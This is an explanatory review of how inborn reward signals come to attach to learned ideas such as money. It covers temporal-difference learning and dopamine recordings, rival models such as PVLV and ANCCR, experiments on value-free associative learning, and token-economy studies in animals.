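# How inborn reward signals come to attach to learned ideas such as money and rank: the computational models and their evidence

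## Inborn rewards, learned values and the question between them

A newborn has no concept of money or reputation, but as an adult the same person may work long hours for pay and mind being passed over for promotion. Research on reward learning, which draws on psychology, neuroscience and computer science, tries to explain how people come to want these things.

Most researchers in the field roughly agree that babies like milk and warmth and dislike pain without being taught, and that the brain's signals in response to these things train the rest of the brain. Through this training, the brain gradually learns what tends to come before each of them. Wants for learned things somehow grow out of the same process, but nobody has settled how. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long review of what neuroscience might offer to designers of AI systems, calls it "an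 open question" how the brain builds a reward such as money out of the rewards that the genes supply.

### Terms

A *primary reward* is a reward signal that the brain produces without having learned to, such as the one for a sweet taste when hungry. Here "reward" means the signal rather than the food, because food has no reward value until the brain assigns one. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* illustrates this with a theory by Keramati and Gutkin, in which the body has a preferred level, or set point, for quantities such as water and energy. Movement towards the set point produces positive reward, and movement away produces negative reward. If a thirsty person is 10 units from the set point before a drink and 7 units from it afterwards, the drink produces a reward of 3, though the same drink an hour later may produce none.

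The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls guesses in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that there are something like 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, each with its own genes. Salt, for instance, is rewarding to an animal short of salt, and bitterness is a punisher because it can mean poison. Animals apparently did not evolve a detector for every need. An animal that lacks some vitamin seems to learn by association which food made it feel better, according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. So some foods, like money, appear to gain value through learning.

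*Learned value* is the brain's current estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, cue or idea. The jingle of an ice-cream van has a high learned value for a child who has bought ice cream from it. The brain corrects these estimates using the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected a moment before. In *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, the best-known rule of this kind, each estimate moves towards the estimate made one step later, so value can spread backwards from the ice cream to the jingle, then to the street corner where the van usually stops.

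A *conditioned reinforcer* strengthens behaviour only because of its past link to a primary reward. Dog trainers create one by pairing the sound of a clicker with food, after which the dog repeats whatever it was doing when it heard the click. The click is the reinforcer, and its learned value is an estimate in the dog's brain. A *generalised reinforcer* is a conditioned reinforcer that can be exchanged for many different rewards. Money is the standard example, since even a person who is neither hungry nor cold can use it.

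Researchers disagree about whether admiration is an inborn or a learned reward. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* follows the behaviourist B. F. Skinner in dividing rewards into primary (inborn) and secondary (acquired). It counts a mother's touch as primary and a thumbs-up on Facebook as secondary, since the thumbs-up matters for the social appreciation it brings. This leaves open whether the appreciation itself is primary. Mineault and colleagues list "social recognition" as a primary drive, alongside food and sleep.

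The *world model* is the learned store of concepts and expectations with which an animal predicts events. People use theirs to find the bathroom at home in the dark. Animals can build one without any reward. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the classic demonstration from the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues, in which rats that had wandered through a maze with no food in it later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* describes more recent work that extends the idea of such a mental map beyond space to conceptual knowledge and abstract thought. "Debt" and "promotion" would be such concepts.

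*Model-free* choice uses stored value estimates, while *model-based* choice uses a world model to work out the consequences of each option. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* gives the example of a commuter who stops at the same coffee shop every morning without thinking about it, which is close to the model-free end. When the shop is shut, the commuter has to picture the alternatives and may decide to make coffee at home, which is model-based. Model-free choice takes little computation but adapts slowly. Model-based choice adapts at once, but the computation it needs grows steeply as plans get longer. With three options at every step, a ten-step plan has 59,049 branches to check.

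Experimenters tell the two apart by changing what an outcome is worth after training. Dolan and Dayan describe a study by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned that one action brought one food and another action brought a different food. The experimenters then fed them one of the foods until they would eat no more of it, and tested them without delivering any food. The volunteers chose the action for that food less often. They had no new experience of the action, so they must have used knowledge of what it led to. By contrast, rats trained for a long time on certain schedules keep pressing the lever for a food they no longer want.

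### The brain parts involved

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs many reflexes and does a fast, crude analysis of sights and sounds. Some neurons in its upper part, the midbrain, release the chemical messenger dopamine. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, report that these neurons receive input from more than 30 brain areas and that their brief bursts of firing encode reward prediction error. Inborn signals reach them by several routes. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* traces one from the hypothalamus, where certain cells relay how well hydrated the body is, and *The parabrachial nucleus is a critical link* describes a brainstem relay that carries pain and apparently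 taste. The dopamine neurons project heavily to the striatum, a large structure deep under the cortex. Researchers think the striatum stores much of learned value. Its outer part matters more for habits and its inner part for planned choice. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, helps attach good or bad expectations to neutral cues. *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles* summarises findings that stimulating one pathway out of the amygdala can make an animal seek reward, while stimulating others can make it fearful. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, holds most of the world model. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, recorded from the part of the cortex just above the eyes in rats and found neurons that had learned the link between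 two cues during a phase of training without reward.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, sorts these parts into two groups in *Two subsystems* (last revised in 2026), and his names for them recur in this literature. In his account, the *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts out producing useless output and learns everything within a lifetime. The *Steering Subsystem* is the mostly hardwired remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it sends the Learning Subsystem its reward signals. Byrnes claims that all motivations ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. Mineault and colleagues agree that adult rewards derive from the genome in the end, but they give the cortex a larger role. They think it may learn to compute new features of the world and send the results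 directly to the dopamine neurons, so that a richer cortex allows new kinds of reward.

### Three answers

The simplest account of why adults want money is that it is a means to other things. An adult wants food, comfort and company, knows from a world model that money buys them, and wants money only as long as it does. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". The means account requires only primary rewards and the ability to plan. It predicts that the desire will change as soon as the person learns that money's use has changed. If a government cancels a banknote overnight, everyone who reads the news should stop wanting it.

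On another account, money carries stored value of its own. Each purchase transfers some of the value of the goods to the money, through TD learning or something like it, until the sight of money produces a good feeling even when the person isn't thinking of buying anything. Mineault and colleagues consider this route plausible for money but do not present it as a finding. This account predicts that the feeling will lag behind what the person knows. Someone who knows that a kind of banknote is void should still feel slightly drawn to one on the pavement, and the pull should fade only after repeated disappointment.

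These two accounts are hard to separate. When conditions stay the same, a well-trained stored value and a careful calculation converge on the same number, because both estimate the same future reward. They differ only when something changes, either in the body's needs or in what leads to what, so the informative experiments mostly introduce such a change after training. Even then, a quick change of preference may not prove that planning produced it directly. Dolan and Dayan discuss evidence that the brain's planner may train its stored values by replaying remembered or simulated events while the animal rests. If so, a stored value could shift without new experience in the outside world.

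The remaining possibility is that an inborn signal responds to something closely tied to the learned idea. For example, a rich person may get friendly attention, and the brain may have an inborn reward for friendly attention. The reward for being rich would then be partly primary, although genes don't specify a response to banknotes. Mill partly allowed for this with power and fame, which he thought gave some immediate pleasure. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of a scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague and feels shame at once, although nothing in the hypothalamus represents "colleague" or "admired". Byrnes explains such cases with what he calls *Thought Assessors*, circuits in the Learning Subsystem that learn to anticipate particular inborn signals and so come to respond to learned concepts that genes could not have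 specified. On the inborn-signal account, the want lasts as long as the signal keeps arriving. Cancelling the banknote would affect the want only if the admirers also left, and a fortune that nobody hears about should be less satisfying than the same fortune in public view.

Mill also wrote that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and that it keeps growing as the desires money could satisfy fall away. The first two accounts have trouble explaining this. If people wanted money purely as a means, its appeal should fall along with its uses. A stored value could outlast those uses for a while, but it should not rise as they disappear, because experience keeps correcting it. An inborn signal could explain the miser's desire if hoarding kept triggering it, perhaps through a feeling of safety. However, Mill's observation is informal, and the inborn-signal account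 is so flexible that someone can make up a signal to explain almost any human want. The account becomes testable only when its proponents specify what the signal responds to and what would switch it off.

All three answers could be true at once of the same person and the same banknote. For each case that follows, it matters which of the three the evidence supports and whether the experiment could have distinguished between them.

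### Three kinds of claim

Writers on this subject move quickly between claims that rest on very different support, and it helps to keep them separate from the start.

Some claims rest on fitting learning rules to behaviour. A researcher uses a learning rule to predict an animal's choices and compares it with rival rules. The standard example in people is a two-stage gambling task by Daw and colleagues, which Dolan and Dayan review. Suppose option A usually leads to room X and rarely to room Y. A player picks A, lands in Y, and wins. Model-free learning makes the player more likely to pick A again, because a win followed it. A player who uses a model of the task switches to the other option, because it is more likely to lead back to Y. Real players did some of both, and a rule that mixed the two fitted them best, with large differences from person to person. When players had to do a second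 demanding task at the same time, their choices mostly followed the model-free pattern. These results are good evidence about the structure of people's choices, but they do not locate anything in the brain, and another rule that nobody compared might fit as well.

Other claims rest on measured neural signals. Daw and colleagues also scanned their players and found a signal reflecting model-based predictions in the lower part of the striatum, where earlier studies had found model-free prediction errors. The signal reflected these predictions most in the players whose choices were most model-based. A signal's location in this region therefore doesn't show that the calculation behind it is model-free. Recordings from single cells are more specific than scans. Mineault and colleagues describe such evidence from songbirds, which memorise a tutor's song and practise until they match it. The birds'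 dopamine neurons fire in bursts when their own singing comes out better than expected and dip when it comes out worse. This reward signal is computed against a learned memory, and it is among the clearest measured cases of something learned entering the reward system. Evidence is stronger still when experimenters intervene. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* reports that rehydrating an animal's body, apart from any taste or swallowing, is enough to drive learning, and that this learning requires the midbrain dopamine neurons.

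The third sort of claim is a proposed circuit that nobody has yet found, such as Byrnes's Thought Assessors. Byrnes predicts that there are perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring structures, each trained on a different inborn signal. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years. He cites two findings that fit the idea of an elaborate inborn teaching system. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types sits in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified hypothalamic neurons that help make isolation unpleasant for mice. Neither finding shows a connection from a learned concept to an inborn signal,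 which the theory requires. Marblestone also reads the songbird data as a sign of something like a Thought Assessor. The recordings are solid, but his interpretation is still a proposal.

If a simulated agent with a proposed circuit learns to seek the right things, the simulation shows that the circuit can work, at least in a world as simple as the simulated one. Only measurements on brains can show whether brains use it.

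## Dopamine neurons that shift from juice to the signal before it

The case for TD learning in the brain began largely with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared these recordings with a learning rule that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The neurons' firing rose and fell much like one quantity in the rule, the reward prediction error.

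In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired their burst in response to the light and no longer to the juice. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room marked that moment, so the dip must reflect a stored expectation of when the juice was due.

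Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons produced these bursts, which looked much alike from neuron to neuron. A morsel of apple had the same effect as a drop of juice, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not. In a further experiment by Schultz and his co-workers, juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again, even in trained monkeys. The neurons' firing dipped at the usual time of delivery only when the juice was late.

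### TD learning, worked through

TD learning stores a value estimate, V, for each situation. Each time the animal moves from one situation to the next, the rule computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any primary reward that arrives during the step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which shrinks whatever lies one step further off. The rule then corrects the estimate for the situation that the animal has just left:

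V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error goes into the correction.

Suppose each trial consists of a cue, a delay and then juice worth 1, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and all value estimates start at 0. On the first trial, the step from cue to delay changes nothing, because both have a value of 0. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. Half of this is added to the delay's value, raising it to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from cue to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 before any juice has come, and the cue's value rises to 0.225. The juice then produces an error of only 0.5, and the delay's value rises to 0.75. After the third trial, the delay's value is 0.875 and the cue's is 0.45. With more trials, the delay's value approaches 1 and the cue's approaches 0.9.

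The cue's appearance also produces an error. The animal can't predict when the cue will come, and simple versions of the model treat the wait before it as worth 0, so the error is 0.9 times whatever the cue is worth at the time.

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the juice comes | Value of cue afterwards | Value of delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
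| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first row matches the untrained monkey, whose dopamine neurons fire a burst at the juice. The last row matches the trained monkey, whose neurons fire a burst at the cue and do not respond to the juice. If the trained monkey gets no juice, the error at the time the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the dip in firing.

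The cue in this example is never followed directly by juice, so r is 0 every time the rule updates the cue's value. All of that value comes from the delay, whose value comes from the juice. A picture that always came before the cue would approach 0.81, and a sound before the picture would approach 0.73. So something that is never followed directly by juice can gain value if it regularly comes before something that already has value. Experiments in which monkeys work for tokens, the subject of the next section, test this. Schultz and colleagues predicted that after training on one light, then a second light, then juice, the neurons would burst only at the first light. They also predicted that if the experimenter then left out the second light, the neurons would dip when it was due, even though the light is not itself a reward.

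The rule also limits what gains value. If a light already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, animals learn almost nothing about the sound, an effect psychologists call *blocking*. TD learning explains this because the food produces no prediction error, so the sound gains no value.

Learned value also fades slowly. If the juice stops for good once the cue is worth 0.9 and the delay is worth 1, the first trial without juice lowers the delay to 0.5 but leaves the cue at 0.9. The second lowers the delay to 0.25 and the cue to 0.675. The stored-value account predicts the same lag for a cancelled banknote.

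Schultz and colleagues saw a weakness in the theory from the start. The error is a single number, and the neurons fire much the same burst for apple as for juice. An animal that learned from this number alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. The researchers expected other brain systems to keep track of what kind of reward was coming.

### How closely dopamine follows the rule

Later recordings tested the match in more detail. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the burst at a cue grows with both the probability and the amount of the predicted reward, and a cue for a likely small reward produces the same burst as a cue for an unlikely large one with the same average value. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the chance of reward rose towards the end. Expected future reward was highest in the middle of the sequence,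 and the monkeys' dopamine responses followed the TD error throughout.

Other experimenters have triggered dopamine release artificially with optogenetics, which puts a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons so that light can switch them on. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews studies in which mice spent more time where light set off their dopamine neurons, and poked their noses or pressed levers to get the light. Some mice kept pressing even when they also got a shock to the feet. Dopamine bursts can evidently strengthen behaviour, but many kinds of reward signal would do the same, so these studies don't show that the dopamine signal is a TD error.

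The middle rows of the table allow a more specific test. On the third trial, the largest error falls during the delay between the cue and the juice, when nothing happens. If dopamine is a TD error, the burst should therefore move back through the delay to the cue over successive trials. For years nobody saw this. TD learning could still be right, because versions with eligibility traces can update the cue as soon as the juice arrives, so that the burst jumps over the delay. But one of the most distinctive predictions of the simplest version remained unconfirmed.

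*Dopamine neurons response during reward-based learning reflects temporal shift* (Oishi, 2023) describes how Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues looked for the shift in 2022 by measuring dopamine signals in the lower striatum while animals learned that an odour meant water. Over training, the response to the water shrank and the response to the odour grew. Using a sensor for dopamine itself, the researchers also saw the peak move gradually earlier over the trials. It shifted in the same way when the animals relearned the task with the odours reversed. Medical Xpress' *Study draws new link between dopamine-based reward learning and machine learning* (2022) quotes their conclusion that they had found "a long-sought link" between dopamine and the algorithm. The finding is strong evidence for stepwise learning in that setting, because a model in which the reward response simply fades while the cue response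 grows would not predict a peak in between.

Other experiments fit TD learning less well. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the mice's dopamine response to predicted water fell within a single session, but the response to the odour took weeks to build up. TD learning can produce some lag. In the simulation by Schultz and colleagues, the model also learned when to expect the juice well before any burst reached the earliest cue. But it has trouble explaining a lag this long, or why the mice were licking in anticipation long before the odour response had built up. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, the reward response did not shrink at all. It measured 0.82 (in standardised units) over the first hundred trials and 1.16 over trials 700 to 800, a difference that could easily be chance, while the cue response rose steadily. The paper's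 alternative is that dopamine controls how fast an animal learns from what it does.

Some of the disagreement may come from where in the circuit researchers look. The most direct evidence so far on how the circuit could compute a TD error comes from a preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025). Mice smelled an odour and then, on three trials out of four, received a light pulse instead of a natural reward. The pulse released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, and the researchers had matched its effect to that of a drop of water. Over training, dopamine began to rise at the odour, the response to the expected pulse shrank, and a dip appeared when the pulse failed to come.

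They then found that striatal neurons carrying the D1 dopamine receptor had come to respond more to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine pulse itself, as expected of a value estimate. In untrained mice, the researchers switched on these D1 neurons in various patterns. Dopamine neurons fired when the D1 activity began and dipped when it stopped. Under steady D1 activity, they settled slightly below their resting rate, as the TD equation requires when γ is below 1. For example, a constant value of 1 with γ = 0.9 gives an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at each step. The wiring between the striatum and the midbrain therefore seems to turn a value into a change in value without any training.

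The artificially learned response to the odour was weak, though, at only about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that their stimulation was too small and local, or that natural reward involves something else as well. To check the circuit under normal conditions, they used a drug to silence the same part of the accumbens in mice that had learned to expect real water. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew, as if the mice had partly lost their expectation, while the response to unexpected water stayed the same.

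### Two systems for juice and for the cue

TD learning uses a single mechanism for the responses to the reward and the cue. Randall O'Reilly and colleagues proposed a model that separates them, PVLV (primary value and learned value). *Timing and expectation of reward* describes a primary-value part that signals the reward itself through a direct connection from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons. A set of neurons in the nucleus accumbens gradually learns to cancel this signal when the reward is expected. The learned-value part is in the amygdala, which learns to trigger a dopamine burst when the cue appears. This learning happens when the reward arrives. The amygdala still holds a representation of the cue, and the dopamine burst from the reward links the cue to the reward.

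PVLV therefore does not require value to move back gradually through the delay. It also lets the two responses change at different speeds, which fits the mice whose water response fell within a session while their odour response took weeks to change. The gradual shift that Amo and colleagues saw is evidence against PVLV, at least as a complete explanation, because the model would not produce a moving peak during the delay.

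The model's account of timing is also weak. The cancelling neurons rely on a signal that ramps up from the cue to the expected time of reward. The cerebellum is the suggested source, but nobody has explained how the ramp would adjust to different delays. The model also implies that juice arriving early should set off a smaller burst than juice given without warning. The monkeys' dopamine neurons did respond to early juice, so testing this would mean comparing the sizes of the two bursts.

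PVLV resembles Byrnes's picture, in which an inborn signal trains predictors in the amygdala and elsewhere. PVLV specifies the signal's source and route, and experimenters can interfere with either. *Timing and expectation of reward* presents a rival model that borrows much of PVLV's layout, which suggests that the division of labour has more support than the details of PVLV's timing.

### Looking backwards from the reward

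Jeong and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in 2022. Whereas TD learning estimates how much reward will follow a cue, their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), works backwards from the reward and estimates how often the cue came before it. If a bell rings a hundred times a day and food comes ten times, always after a ring, then food follows only 10 per cent of the rings, but a ring precedes the food every time. On this account, dopamine signals that something has happened whose causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues argued that their model explained dopamine responses in mice that TD learning could not.

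*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The researchers trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that led to water three times out of four. Some trials had neither odour nor water. The researchers then began giving some of the mice water on most of these blank trials, without warning. Others got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. Odour A still led to water three times out of four, and in both groups it now came before half of all the drops.

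When the extra water came without a cue, the mice licked less at odour A, and the dopamine response to it shrank over five sessions. When odour C signalled the extra water, the mice kept licking at A as before, and the dopamine response fell less. Simple measures of how much odour A raised the chance of water, whether calculated forwards or backwards, were the same in both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Qian and colleagues' simulations of ANCCR did not reproduce the dopamine responses either.

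TD learning can explain the result through the value of the waiting period before the odour, which the table above set to 0. If water sometimes arrives without a cue, waiting gains value, so odour A's arrival is a smaller improvement. If waiting were worth 0.4, the error at the cue in the earlier example would fall from 0.81 to 0.41. When odour C signals the extra water, the water is one step further from the waiting period, so waiting gains less value.

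Not every TD model did this. Versions that ignored the waiting period predicted no change in either group, and a version that tracked time perfectly predicted a fall in both. The successful version assumed that the mouse first knows the next trial is some way off and later expects it soon, but is unsure when it has passed from one state to the other. A theory that can choose its own list of states can fit nearly anything. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training small artificial neural networks on the same odours and rewards, with the TD error as the only feedback and no list of states supplied. The networks matched the mice and developed internal states much like those the researchers had built by hand.

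In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective account by proposing that mice come to treat odours A and C as much the same, since both precede water. On this account, when C comes before the extra water, every drop still follows an odour, and the shared link between odours and water protects what the mice learned about A. Unannounced water weakens both the shared link and the specific link between A and water. Qian and colleagues' own networks lend this some support, because their internal responses to C and A were nearly identical, but this is only a hint about how mice treat the two odours.

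Shortening the gap between odour C and its water could help distinguish the two explanations. Qian and colleagues' model predicts that this would further reduce the response to odour A. If the mice are instead lumping the odours together, there is no obvious reason to expect that.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount an animal learns per reward grows in proportion to the time between rewards, whereas in the worked example each trial teaches a fixed share of the error, however far apart the trials are. Mice that got a reward every ten minutes would learn about ten times as much from each as mice that got one every minute, so the two groups would have learned roughly the same after an hour. The total training time needed stayed the same over a twenty-fold range in the number of experiences, and the rule also held for learning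 about shocks. The rule follows from the retrospective theory without extra assumptions. TD learning can match it only with an added learning rate that depends on the interval, and giving a low value to long waits between trials isn't enough.

The dispute is unresolved. The experiment with odour C favours TD learning, unless the reply about similar odours is correct, and the spacing results favour the retrospective account. Both are better tests than the original monkey recordings, which fitted TD learning well but were not designed to rule out a rival such as the retrospective account.

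### Links without value

Researchers who accept that dopamine signals an error still disagree about what animals learn from it. In TD learning, the error changes a value. Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and others have argued that animals can also use the error to learn which events lead to which others, with no value involved.

Their argument depends on two ways of linking a neutral cue to food. In *second-order conditioning*, a rat learns that a tone means food and then that a light comes before the tone. In *sensory preconditioning*, the rat first learns that the light comes before the tone, when neither signals food, and then that the tone means food. After either procedure, rats expect food when the light comes on, although the light and the food have never occurred together. TD learning with stored values explains only second-order conditioning, where the tone already has value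 to pass back to the light. In preconditioning, the tone had no value when the light came before it, so the rat must be using its world model.

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether rats would work to produce different kinds of cue. The rats worked for a cue that had directly preceded food and for a second-order cue, but not for a preconditioned one. So a rat can know that a light leads to food without the light being a conditioned reinforcer.

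Blocking or triggering dopamine affects learning about neutral cues as well as rewards. In an experiment without rewards, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, gave rats drugs that block dopamine receptors before pairing two neutral cues. Later they paired one of the cues with a mild shock. The drugged rats showed less fear of the other cue, which suggests that they had learned the link between the two cues less well.

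*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, a later study by Sharpe and other colleagues, tested whether dopamine also adds value to a cue. Artificial dopamine bursts led rats to go to the food cup more when they met a cue, so they had learned that it led to food, but they would not work to get the cue itself. Because a few bursts might have been too few to add value, a second experiment used many more. In preconditioning, rats respond more strongly after several pairings of the neutral cues, but less strongly after too many, such as 48 instead of the usual 12. The extra bursts weakened the response, as too many pairings do, which is the result expected if dopamine strengthens the link between the cues. If it added value, the response should have grown stronger.

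Supporters of the value account can point to the studies in which mice pressed levers for dopamine. The two findings don't quite contradict each other, because a dopamine burst may strengthen the action that produced it without making the cue before it worth working for. Campbell and colleagues found value-like activity in the striatum after dopamine pulses alone, but they didn't test whether mice would work for the odour, and the activity may reflect a learned prediction of any kind. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a more direct test by Maes and colleagues. Rats learned that a tone meant food, and then that a light came before the tone. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons at the change from light to tone, the rats later responded less to the light. This showed that dopamine was needed, as any TD model would predict. But the silencing may have kept the light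 from gaining value or from becoming linked to the tone, and the experiment did not distinguish these possibilities.

In some of these tasks, the animal's knowledge also affects the prediction error. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that the dopamine dip after a missing reward shrank as mice became expert, and that its size depended on whether the mouse's own mistake or the experimenter had caused the omission. An expert mouse that knows it has chosen wrongly already expects no reward, so the error is small. A TD model can accommodate this if it includes the animal's beliefs about the task, but its value estimates then depend on a world model, which makes model-free and model-based learning hard to separate.

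### What each account implies for money

All of these experiments used lights, tones or odours, usually seconds before a reward. Applying their results to an idea such as money or a promotion assumes that the brain treats a concept represented in the cortex much as it treats an odour, and none of the experiments tested that.

If TD learning is right, value can pass back beyond money to a payslip or a job offer. The main difficulty is the delay before the reward. From their dopamine recordings, Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, close to an earlier estimate of 0.56. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away has less than 0.2 per cent of the value of an immediate one. Another laboratory estimated about 0.9, which would still leave only about a third of the value after ten seconds. Extra cues along the way wouldn't help, since the discount applies to the time that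 passes. Learning from pay that arrives at the end of the month needs some further mechanism, and the later sections on long delays discuss the candidates.

In PVLV, learning happens when the reward arrives. Coins would gain value because a child still has them in mind when tasting the sweet. The value of a bank balance is harder to explain this way, because a balance only ever comes before other learned things. PVLV would need either a memory that lasts until the reward or a way for dopamine bursts at learned cues to drive further learning.

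In the retrospective account, the time between purchases matters more than their number, so a rare treat bought with saved coins should teach more than one of many daily snacks. Money should gain value when people look back from their rewards and usually find that money came before them, and it should gain less for someone who gets most good things free. TD learning also predicts this smaller gain, because unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so observing it would not settle which account is right.

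If dopamine mainly teaches links between events, as Sharpe and colleagues' results suggest, then people learn what money leads to, and want it when they work out what it will bring. This is close to the view of money as a means. But the rats also worked for a second-order cue, which complicates this account. By analogy, a child who learns that coins come before trips to the shop, and only later that the shop sells sweets, might think of sweets on seeing a coin without finding the coin itself rewarding. A child who already loved the shop before learning about coins might come to like coins for their own sake.

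## Monkeys that work for tokens

If value can pass back from juice to a light, it should also pass to an object that an animal earns, keeps and later spends. Psychologists have tested this since the 1930s with tokens such as poker chips, small lamps or circles on a screen. The animal works for tokens and exchanges them for food or drink. Tokens are the closest thing to money in an animal laboratory, and the experimenter controls what they can be exchanged for, how much work it takes to earn them and whether they keep their value.

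In 1936 the psychologist J. B. Wolfe published experiments in which chimpanzees exchanged poker chips for food and water. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which a yellow chip bought water and a black chip bought peanuts. Wolfe deprived three chimpanzees of either food or water for 16 hours, switching between the two every two days, and then let them choose chips. All three generally chose the chip that bought what they had gone without. Other chimpanzees showed this preference more strongly after 24 hours without one of the goods and some of the other.

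This behavior could reflect planning, with the chimpanzees wanting chips for what they could get in exchange. But each animal had used the chips both when hungry and when thirsty, so it could also have learned one set of chip values for each condition, without planning. A better test would put an animal into a need that it had never felt while using the chips.

*Token Reinforcement* (Hackenberg, 2009) reviews the research that followed and sorts the functions of tokens into four groups. Tokens can reinforce the behaviour that earns them, organise its timing and signal what the animal can do next, and losing them can act as a punishment. In nearly all the animal experiments, each token bought only one kind of reward, so it was more like a meal voucher than money.

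### Tokens that buy more than one thing

Skinner argued in 1953 that a generalised reinforcer, which can be exchanged for several rewards, should be stronger and more durable than one linked to a single reward, because the animal will usually need at least one of those rewards. Sixty years later there was little evidence either way. DeFulio and colleagues knew of a few studies, which had found weak effects that soon faded. They suspected that the signals in those studies had been too brief and had disappeared by the time the reward came, whereas a token stays in view until the animal spends it.

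Six pigeons were trained in a chamber with food at one end and water at the other. A peck on one key lit a small lamp, which served as a token. Red tokens bought water, green tokens bought food, and white tokens bought either. Pecks on another key opened an exchange period, in which the bird could spend all the tokens it had earned.

When the researchers raised the number of pecks needed to open an exchange from one to 100, the birds saved up more tokens before each exchange, much as people who live far from a shop buy more on each trip. In sessions where the lamps stayed dark and only a short tone marked each token, the birds saved far fewer tokens, although the rules were otherwise the same.

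Later, when water was scarce, the birds could earn tokens of all three colours, and they spent 92 per cent of their white tokens on water. The clearest comparison was between red and white tokens, which each took one peck to earn and could be exchanged for water. Four of the six birds mostly chose white. On average, the birds earned 3.65 white tokens for every red one, but the ratio for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to about 10, and DeFulio and colleagues advise caution.

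The birds were also more willing to keep working for white tokens as the number of pecks required rose. When food was scarce and a green or red token required 25 pecks, the birds stopped earning those colours altogether. In some cases, they did not cut back as much on white tokens until each required 100 pecks. The layout probably explains part of this difference, because a hungry bird at the water end could get food only by earning white tokens and, in effect, carrying them to the other side.

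In these experiments only one good was scarce at a time, and the white tokens became almost a second kind of water or food token. Tan and Hackenberg's *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers* (2015) came closer to a real economy, because its six pigeons had to earn all their food and water when they worked for white tokens. The researchers raised the number of pecks required step by step, up to 1,500 if a bird kept going, and noted the point at which earnings began to fall faster than the requirement rose. On a scale that adjusts for how much the birds consumed, that point was about 331 for food tokens, 215 for white tokens and 99 for water tokens.

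White tokens therefore came second, lower than Skinner's argument implies. Spending one took an extra peck, because the bird had to choose food or water, though Tan and Hackenberg think this mattered little. In another test, where the number of pecks needed to earn a token rose within each session, the three token types did not differ reliably.

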